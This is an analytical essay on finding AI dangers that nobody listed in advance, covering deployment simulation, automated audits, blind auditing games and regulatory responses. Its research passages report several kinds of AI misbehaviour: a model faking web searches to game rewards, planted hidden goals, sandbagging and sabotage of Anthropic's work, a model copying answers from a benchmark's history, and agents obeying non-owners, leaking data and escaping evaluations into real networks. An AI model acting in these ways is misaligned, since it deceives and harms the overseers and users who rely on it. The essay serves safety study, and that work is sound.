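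The forecasts are checked against behaviour after release in three ways. Taxonomy coverage is a structural check of whether any important misbehaviour appeared that was missing from the list of forecast misbehaviours. Directional accuracy measures whether the forecasts correctly predicted if each listed misbehaviour would become more or less common. Rate calibration measures how close the forecast rates were to the real ones. The last two checks are parametric because they take the list as given.

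Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. Their analysis of the earlier models was retrospective, using data they already had.

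### One new misbehaviour, found in retrospect

The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during this period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They call this calculator hacking and regard it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. When they later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the automated audit detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the public did.

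Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, based on one relatively common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits the researchers' prediction. But the auditor would miss any misbehaviour it can't recognise, both before and after release, and the list would still look complete.

Rare behaviours are harder to find. If a model misbehaves in some way in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, a simulation of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is under 10%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

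One case among 100,000 is also easy to overlook. The plan for GPT-5.4 assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, the audit should therefore catch any behaviour more common than about one in 35,000. In a sample of 100,000, a behaviour would need a rate of about 0.016% to have a 95% probability of appearing at least ten times, which is five times the rate needed for it to appear at least once.

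A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This should help with rare forms of known dangers, but for an unlisted danger, somebody would first have to guess which conversations are likely to provoke it.

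### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual test for these categories reuses difficult prompts from past conversations in which models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

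Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts involved extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they predicted no change each time, but the real rate rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 to 18. Without that category, the simulation would still have been right more often, in 9 of 10 cases compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

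The forecast rates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. That sounds good, but many rates barely change between releases, so a forecaster could do well by assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than this assumption (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. Six of the categories show how mixed the results were:

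| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but before the release nobody knows which categories will have them.

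The forecast for calculator hacking was the least accurate. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the real rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulated setting and the real one. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, most of the largest errors remained, so changes in what people asked could not explain them. They estimate that a perfectly realistic setting would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main problem.

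The same fault could have affected the search for new misbehaviour. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a simulation of 100,000 conversations would contain only one or two cases of calculator hacking. If GPT-5.1's simulation had understated the behaviour as badly, the audit might well have missed it. A parametric error can hide a structural one, because an auditor can't add a behaviour to the list if the simulation hardly ever produces it.

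### Realism, tools and outside testers

Deployment simulation has an advantage over conventional evaluations when a model might behave better because it knows it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of records from conventional evaluations.

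Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses. In a trial based on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, an AI judge compared real sessions with simulated ones and tried to identify the real one in each pair. At first, it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

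A convincing simulation can still lack a weakness that matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through real flaws in OpenAI's systems, and a simulated network would probably contain such flaws only if someone had added them.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which misbehaviours are common.

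Old conversations also reflect what people thought an older model could do. If a new model is the first that can design a working weapon or break a cipher, few earlier users will have asked for this in a way that reveals the skill. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even their proposed sampling methods would fail if a danger comes from a new ability that old prompts don't elicit. The method is therefore best at finding new misbehaviour in familiar uses.

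### Following complaints and differences

Searching after release avoids this problem because people are then using the new model's actual abilities. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to check whether the model had done something wrong. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. Without asking what the user meant, the model wrote a macro that deleted entire rows and made no backup.

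The judges also identified known differences between models without being told what to look for. They found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, as users had reported. More capable judges did better on a test set with expert labels, so this kind of search should improve as models do.

However, looking for upset users can miss harmful responses that users like. People enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, and a criminal who gets useful help has no reason to sound upset. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. The judges examined the conversation only because the message described the sender's distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

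Another approach looks for what one model does and others don't. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, break an agent's work into single actions, such as opening a file, and have a language model summarise the purpose of each. They place the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each point p on the map, they calculate how much more often one group of agents, g, acts there than the other groups do:

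Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

Here f(p) is the density of a group's actions around p. A person then looks at the places where the difference is large and decides whether anything is wrong.

This uncovered a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software project and asks the model to rewrite it. The benchmark's makers had left the project's history in place, so a model could look up the original code and copy it. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for searching the history. After the makers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 points each.

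An AI judge could easily have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the same trick on another benchmark, the model called the search "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after reading a report that explained the trick.

Across three test cases, one new and two already known, a reviewer using the map would reach a confirmed problem within about the first four actions. Random sampling took between 6 and 91 actions, or 6 to 23 times as many. However, the method relies on comparing models, so nothing would have stood out if every model had searched the history equally often.

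### Letting AI models write the tests

Some researchers have AI models invent the tests too. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model acts as a scientist and studies another model or a copy of itself. The scientist looks at some of the tasks it has already devised, proposes a new one, and writes code to run and score it. It discards tasks too similar to earlier ones. The model being studied attempts each remaining task several times, and the scientist records what that model can and can't do.

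With GPT-4o as both the scientist and the model being tested, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that the scientist judged interestingly new, in 25 clusters that ranged from puzzles and programming to law. Each task cost about 10 cents. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed a task that required three sums in a row. Human reviewers found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also largely agreed with the automated scores, with an F1 score, which penalises both missed successes and false ones, of 0.86 out of 1. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, which is a problem when looking for dangerous skills at the edge of what a model can do.

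After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of proposals were still new, so by the logic of the Good–Turing estimate, the search was far from complete. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 served as the scientist model, it proposed 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 clusters, many of them stranger and more abstract than GPT-4o's own. A second scientist model can therefore fill some of the gaps left by the first, but the search will still miss any task that neither can generate. The experiments also used only text tasks with a single reply, and the models are now well over a year old.

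Anthropic's Petri searches for misbehaviour rather than skills. A person writes a short "seed" that describes a situation, and an auditor model plays the user and the tools over many turns, adapting to what the tested model does. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. The first version, which Anthropic described in *Petri*, elicited misbehaviour from 14 leading models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more seeds, including some in which several AI agents might collude. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 gave it to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs.

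Petri leaves open what a model does in a situation, but people still choose the situations. Making them realistic also involves a trade-off. More believable seeds and a filter for implausible moves by the auditor roughly halved how often Claude models said they were in a test, but some models overlooked opportunities to misbehave because these had become less obvious. A lower score can therefore mean that a model missed the opportunity to misbehave.

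In a larger search, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) examined six openly available models and collected more than 1,300 patterns of misbehaviour, with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. Some were harmless, such as answering an English question about ethics in Russian, but others could have endangered a user's life. Nobody had planted these behaviours, and some occurred in only 1% of replies to a given kind of prompt.

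The search had broad targets, including harm to users, false claims about the model's own actions and illegal advice. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour so that a judge model could recognise it. The automated search often returned replies that met the wording of these questions but were not really harmful. Over several rounds, people labelled these replies, and an AI agent revised the questions until the judge's labels matched the human labels. The revisions made the search more reliable for behaviours somebody had described, but did not help it detect behaviours outside those descriptions.

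### Hiding a flaw and seeing who finds it

We can't tell from any of these searches how many problems it missed. Blind auditing experiments address this by having one group train a model to have a particular flaw and a second group look for the flaw without knowing what it is. In an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the flaw was a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that rewarded the model during training. Three of four research teams found it.

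Human teams can play such a game only once, but the AI agents described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* can repeat it. A single agent solved Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time and tended to stick with its first theory. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

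*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and was also trained not to confess it. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

When the investigator used only ordinary chat, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which fed the model many varied fragments of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2%. These figures overstate the investigator's practical usefulness in one way, because the scoring doesn't penalize the nine wrong guesses, whereas in real use somebody would have to check all ten. On the other hand, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards,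 and a stronger one would probably do better.

Giving investigators summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the success rate to 30.9%. Petri's standard seeds lean towards high-stakes sabotage, and investigators who read the summaries spent their time on theories such as self-preservation instead of exploring. In one hard case, a model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this plainly, but the investigators mistook it for flattery, a more familiar flaw. Existing concerns can therefore bias even a search that doesn't specify which dangers to look for.

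Two other experiments included benign models, so false alarms can be counted. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute used models that hid part of their ability in some tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to conceal the sabotage.

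| Experiment | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ability, without retraining the models | 2 flawed, 3 sound | 1 of 5 classified correctly; all 3 sound models flagged |
| Hidden ability, with retraining allowed | The same 5 | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Open sabotage, AI auditor alone | 3 flawed, 2 sound | 1 of 3 saboteurs identified |
| Open sabotage, AI auditor and a person | The same 5 | All 5 classified correctly |

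In the first of these rounds, the testers had 160 hours of work between them, and their flagging a model was no evidence that it was hiding anything. The sound models had odd but harmless habits, which their makers had added to cause confusion. Retraining on a single correct example restored the full ability of every flawed model, but it sometimes improved the sound ones too, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it. This may be enough for a capability test, since the evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do. But the example must come from the test in question, so the method can't be used for a skill that no test covers.

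The sabotage experiment used a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. The AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts and nearly always marked sabotage correctly in individual ones, but for two of the three saboteurs, the overall report and average scores did not show this evidence. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Reading these extreme cases was more useful than reading the averages. It also suits a search for unlisted dangers, because an average covers only the traits that somebody chose to score.

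In both experiments, the testers knew what kind of flaw to look for but not which models had it. A developer facing an unlisted danger knows neither. Marks and colleagues' game and *AuditBench* are closer to that situation.

It is unclear whether planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect they may be, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse. Each of their models also had exactly one intended flaw, so the investigator knew there was something to find, whereas a developer doesn't know this and may stop early. But some trainers tried to hide the flaw, which could make it harder to find than one that arose by accident. A success rate of 58% is therefore useful for measuring progress between tools, but it is a poor estimate of the share of real dangers that an audit would catch.

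### Giving people a free hand

Human experts can also search without a script. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes how 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make live AI agents go wrong. The agents had email, a chat service, files, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Some researchers acted as ordinary users and others as attackers. They documented 11 cases. In some, agents obeyed people who were not their owners or disclosed sensitive information.

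Problems like these depend on how an agent, its tools and several people interact, so a test with one model and one user could easily miss them. But nobody knows how many failures there were to find, so we can't tell what share the 11 represent. If two groups had searched separately, the overlap between their findings would have allowed an estimate of the total, as it did when Caseley and colleagues compared two defence contractors' lists of hazards.

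Someone also has to act on what the experts notice, even when it is only a vague impression, which may be all they can offer about a danger nobody has named yet. OpenAI did not act when its testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.

### Finding a skill that nobody has used

These methods mostly look for misbehaviour, but a model can have a dangerous skill for months without misbehaving. Replaying millions of ordinary conversations would not have revealed Claude Mythos Preview's code-breaking ability unless some of them involved attacks on ciphers, and even then the model might have refused to help.

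Even if such a conversation exists, the judge has to be able to assess the reply. Williams and colleagues' grader can detect whether a model complied with a request for violent wrongdoing, but not necessarily whether the advice would work. Judging a new attack on a cipher would require a cryptographer's skill, and the most worrying results are likely to be ones few people or models can check. A general-purpose judge may well mistake a real advance for confident nonsense, or nonsense for a real advance.

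Automated capability discovery comes closest to what evaluators need, because it searches for skills directly and doesn't depend on what users ask. Lu and colleagues' scientist model devised some cryptography tasks, though these were at the level of simple substitution ciphers. To find an unlisted dangerous skill, evaluators would have to give a similar system a strong model without safeguards, realistic tools, and experts who could judge the results. They would also need to secure the findings, since a successful search would produce a working example of the danger.

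## How should decisions allow for threats that remain unlisted?

A company has to decide what to do with a model while some of its dangers are still missing from the list, however widely evaluators search. Nuclear regulators face the same problem with reactors. In guidance by Drouin and colleagues, engineers calculate whether a known omission could matter. They cannot calculate the effect of a failure that no one has recognised, so for those failures the guidance relies on layers of protection, safety margins and monitoring, with corrective action when something goes wrong.

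### Assuming the worst about a known gap

Engineers who deliberately leave something out of a nuclear plant's risk model must show that it could not change the decision. Sometimes this takes no arithmetic. They can ignore avalanches, for example, if the plant is in the middle of a desert. Otherwise they compare the omission with a cut-off. Under one rule, they can drop an event that might start an accident if they expect it less than once in 10 million years of reactor operation, it is less than 1% as frequent as core damage from causes inside the plant, and it would not directly damage the core or bypass the containment. Many small omissions can add up, so under the guidance engineers also consider the total risk of everything they have dropped.

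If analysts can't estimate a risk well, they can use a bounding analysis, which replaces each unknown with its worst credible value. For example, they might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that the sprinklers never work. If the calculated risk is still negligible, a better estimate would not change the decision.

In the insider example from the first section, the decision maker left out attackers from outside the water company. Suppose 20 outside groups might attack in the coming year, and each attack could do at most $5 million of damage. Without testing the model on such attacks, an evaluator could assume that all 20 succeed, which gives an upper limit of $100 million. If the decision maker would accept a loss of $1 billion, the omission is harmless. With 1,000 groups the limit would be $5 billion, and the evaluator would have to test the model after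 all. (These figures are invented.)

Developers could apply this method to threats they have knowingly left off their lists, as Anthropic has with cyberattacks and OpenAI with persuasion. The method will justify fewer omissions as models improve, because the worst credible outcome from a very capable model may be a catastrophe. It also works only for omissions that someone has already identified. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts could believe, so the bound does not cover dangers that would surprise those experts.

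### Margins and layers

A safety margin can cover dangers that no one has identified. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) subtract an allowance for hidden risk from the largest total risk NASA will tolerate, and the known risk must fit within the remainder. The allowance shrinks as flights reveal hidden faults.

An AI developer can imitate this by acting at a lower test score than it otherwise would. As an earlier section explained, a margin on a hacking score gives no information about an unlisted skill that rises separately. The margin's value against unlisted threats therefore depends mostly on what the developer does when a model reaches the lower score. Filtering hacking requests earlier protects only against hacking, while restricting who can use the model earlier also protects against anything else the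 excluded people might have done with it.

Dezfuli and colleagues add a second requirement, that a system be as safe as reasonably practicable. Even if a spacecraft meets its safety target, engineers should make it safer unless the sacrifice in money, time or performance would be disproportionate. They can apply this rule without estimating the hidden risk. For AI, it would favour easy, general precautions, such as keeping complete records and checking that a test environment has no internet connection.

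Defence in depth means putting several independent protections between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster. A reactor's fuel has a metal casing and sits in a steel vessel inside a containment building. These barriers can work even when analysts left the accident out of their assessment. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held in nearly all of the radioactive material, although the Reactor Safety Study had overlooked the poor diagnostic equipment.

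Several layers of safeguards can give strong protection if they fail independently. If each of three layers stops 90% of threats, the probability that a threat gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if one threat in 20 defeats all three layers for the same reason, the probability is about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. A shared failure of this kind happened at Fukushima, where one tsunami flooded nearly all of the backup generators.

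AI safeguards can share a weakness in the same way. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests about viruses, filters its inputs for viruses and monitors its replies for viruses, a danger in another field passes through all three safeguards. Layers that work in different ways protect better. In July 2026, for example, general security monitoring caught the incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, although neither organisation had built it around the evaluation that caused them.

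### Acting on size and general ability

A developer or regulator can require precautions for any sufficiently powerful model, regardless of how it scores on tests for listed threats. The amount of computation used in training is the simplest trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

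A trigger based on a fixed amount of computing misses a small, specialised model that is dangerous in one field, such as biology. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so models below the threshold become more capable over time. A trigger based on general capability would avoid the second problem. For example, a company could limit access to any model that beats the previous best overall benchmark score by a set amount. However, this trigger would treat dangerous and harmless models of equal ability the same way, and nearly every new frontier model might set it off. It would be a reason to take broad precautions for a while, but it wouldn't show which threats to investigate. A company could also stay below it by releasing many small improvements.

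### Releasing in stages, watching and withdrawing

Limiting the first release reduces the harm from an unlisted threat. Suppose a model has an unlisted fault that harms one user in 10,000. If the developer first releases the model to 30,000 people, the fault will harm about three of them on average, with a 95% chance of harming at least one. Releasing the model to 100 million people at once would harm about 10,000.

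A staged release works for faults that are fairly common, that somebody would notice, and that do limited damage each time. It works less well for misuse. The first users of a restricted model are usually trusted partners, so a first month without incidents is weak evidence of what criminals would do with it. A staged release also can't help if the first case is a catastrophe.

Monitoring helps with unlisted threats only when there is time to respond. Drouin and colleagues want operators to set, in advance, measures and limits that reveal declining performance in time to act. For an AI model, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the model and stop it before most of the damage is done. OpenAI did this within days when GPT-4o became too flattering, because users complained at once and the company controlled the servers. A response that took days would be too late for an attack that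 succeeded within an hour, or for a pathogen that was already spreading.

Withdrawal is the broadest remedy, since switching off a model removes all of its capabilities, listed or not. But this works only while the developer controls every copy. If it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if somebody has stolen them, other people can keep running the model and remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights therefore gives up staged release, central monitoring and withdrawal. A developer that plans to publish has a much stronger reason to look for unlisted threats first, and to delay publication while people use a version it can still withdraw.

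### What the law requires companies to report

Until recently, American rules for frontier AI mainly required transparency. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that several state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, and argues that this is no longer enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the company supported. He now wants rules modelled on those for aircraft, with compulsory technical testing.

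Whether a duty to report incidents covers unlisted threats depends on how the law defines an incident. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers therefore have to report such harm even if nobody foresaw how it would happen.

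The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for monitoring after release and sets deadlines for the first report on an incident. Companies have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI learned this nine days after the break-in. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

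SB 53 relies more on named threats. As passed, it gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- access to, or theft of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
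- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from one of a few named causes, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An unlisted danger could therefore do great harm without clearly meeting the definition. The fourth kind of incident is usefully broader in that it covers a warning sign that has not yet hurt anyone.

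Incident reports mostly protect people from repeats of the same kind of incident. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI disclosed one, which suggests that reports can also reveal harm that has already happened elsewhere.

### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for American legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Some of these depend on named threats much more than others.

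Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants these tests to target biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". Making the tests compulsory would therefore mostly make checks for familiar threats more reliable. The government's power to intervene would be wider than that list, since it could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable for any reason.

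OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether an outsider should be able to stop a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the frameworks that the two companies published eight days apart. The evaluator could not block a deployment under OpenAI's framework, while the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's. Only Anthropic's approach lets an outsider act on a danger discovered after release.

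Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would depend less on a list of threats. The OpenAI staff who saw the early signs of the July attack knew most of the facts but did not recognise their importance. An outsider reading the same alerts might have raised the alarm, but could also have missed their importance.

The speed limit doesn't depend on naming a threat. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. It is meant to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding. The wait would also give people time to discover a model's unlisted faults before it passed them on or helped to create worse ones.

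In the incidents described earlier, people took from about three days to about seven months to understand what had gone wrong. The cases are few and uneven, but they suggest that a wait of 60 to 90 days would catch some surprises and miss others.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier for research on better models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay, so it was the kind of general precaution needed against unlisted threats.

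Two analyses have estimated how much time such waits would gain overall. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) the day after Amodei's essay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

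| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI can do all AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do all AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
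| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement, and warns that the figures are very uncertain. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but all the delays in the table are much shorter than that.

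Liability is another way to cover unlisted threats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued if it failed to take reasonable care. Companies would then have a reason to look for threats that regulators had not named. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough, because companies' incentives don't match the public's. A company can't, for example, pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

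### Do unlisted threats justify waiting?

Lifland thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. The United States would use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The aim would be to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's survival until researchers knew with high confidence how to do so safely, which places the burden of proof on developers.

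The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens a 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. The analogy fits unlisted threats well because slowing down prevents a fall only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake, just as monitoring works only if the warning comes before the harm. But the analogy also depends on stopping being safe.

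Amodei disputes this assumption. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Amodei mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries that AI progress would resume from a worse position after a pause. Amodei would combine American rules with tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights, to slow down without losing the lead. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than America's lead.

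Every option has unlisted risks, so an incomplete list of risks can't by itself count against any one option. Kaplan and Garrick made this argument in reply to the critic of reactor safety, and Amodei's objection is a specific case of it.

This is correct as logic, but it does not follow that the unlisted risks cancel out. They cancel only if they are about equally large. Suppose a company is choosing between releasing a model now and waiting six months, with these invented probabilities of disaster:

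| Option | Listed risks | Unlisted risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Wait six months | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The lists of risks from releasing now and from waiting are both incomplete. Waiting has the lower total risk once unlisted risks are included, although releasing now looks safer on the listed risks alone. If the unlisted risks were 2% for both options, they would not affect the choice.

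For a short delay to a single model, there is good reason to expect the unlisted risks of waiting to be smaller than those of release. People know roughly what life is like without the new model, but nobody has lived with it yet. The harms of delay that Amodei describes are serious, but most are already known, so they count as listed risks.

No country has ever enforced a long worldwide halt on a technology with so many uses, and such a halt could have political, military and economic effects that nobody has predicted. Kaplan and Garrick's reply is therefore stronger against an indefinite pause than against a delay of weeks or months.

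Decision makers also have to compare how easily each option can be reversed. A company that waits can still release the model next month, with whatever it has learned in the meantime, but it can't take back weights it has published. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since some patients will die before a treatment arrives, and a country that loses its lead may not regain it. A release through servers that the company controls is partly reversible, because the company can withdraw the model but can't undo harm that has already happened.

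Any burden of proof on developers has to be one they can meet. Nobody can prove that a model has no unlisted dangers, so requiring such proof would be a ban in practice. A more realistic rule could require a developer to show that its safeguards don't all depend on the same list of threats, that outsiders can report and investigate surprises, and that it can switch the model off quickly.

Kaplan and Garrick's account of acceptable risk supports such requirements when they cost little. They argue that a risk is unacceptable, however small, if people could get the same benefit with less risk or reduce the risk at little cost. For example, Anthropic's July search of its records found that its models had reached real companies through an internet connection that should have been closed. Closing it would have prevented the break-ins without anyone having to predict them.
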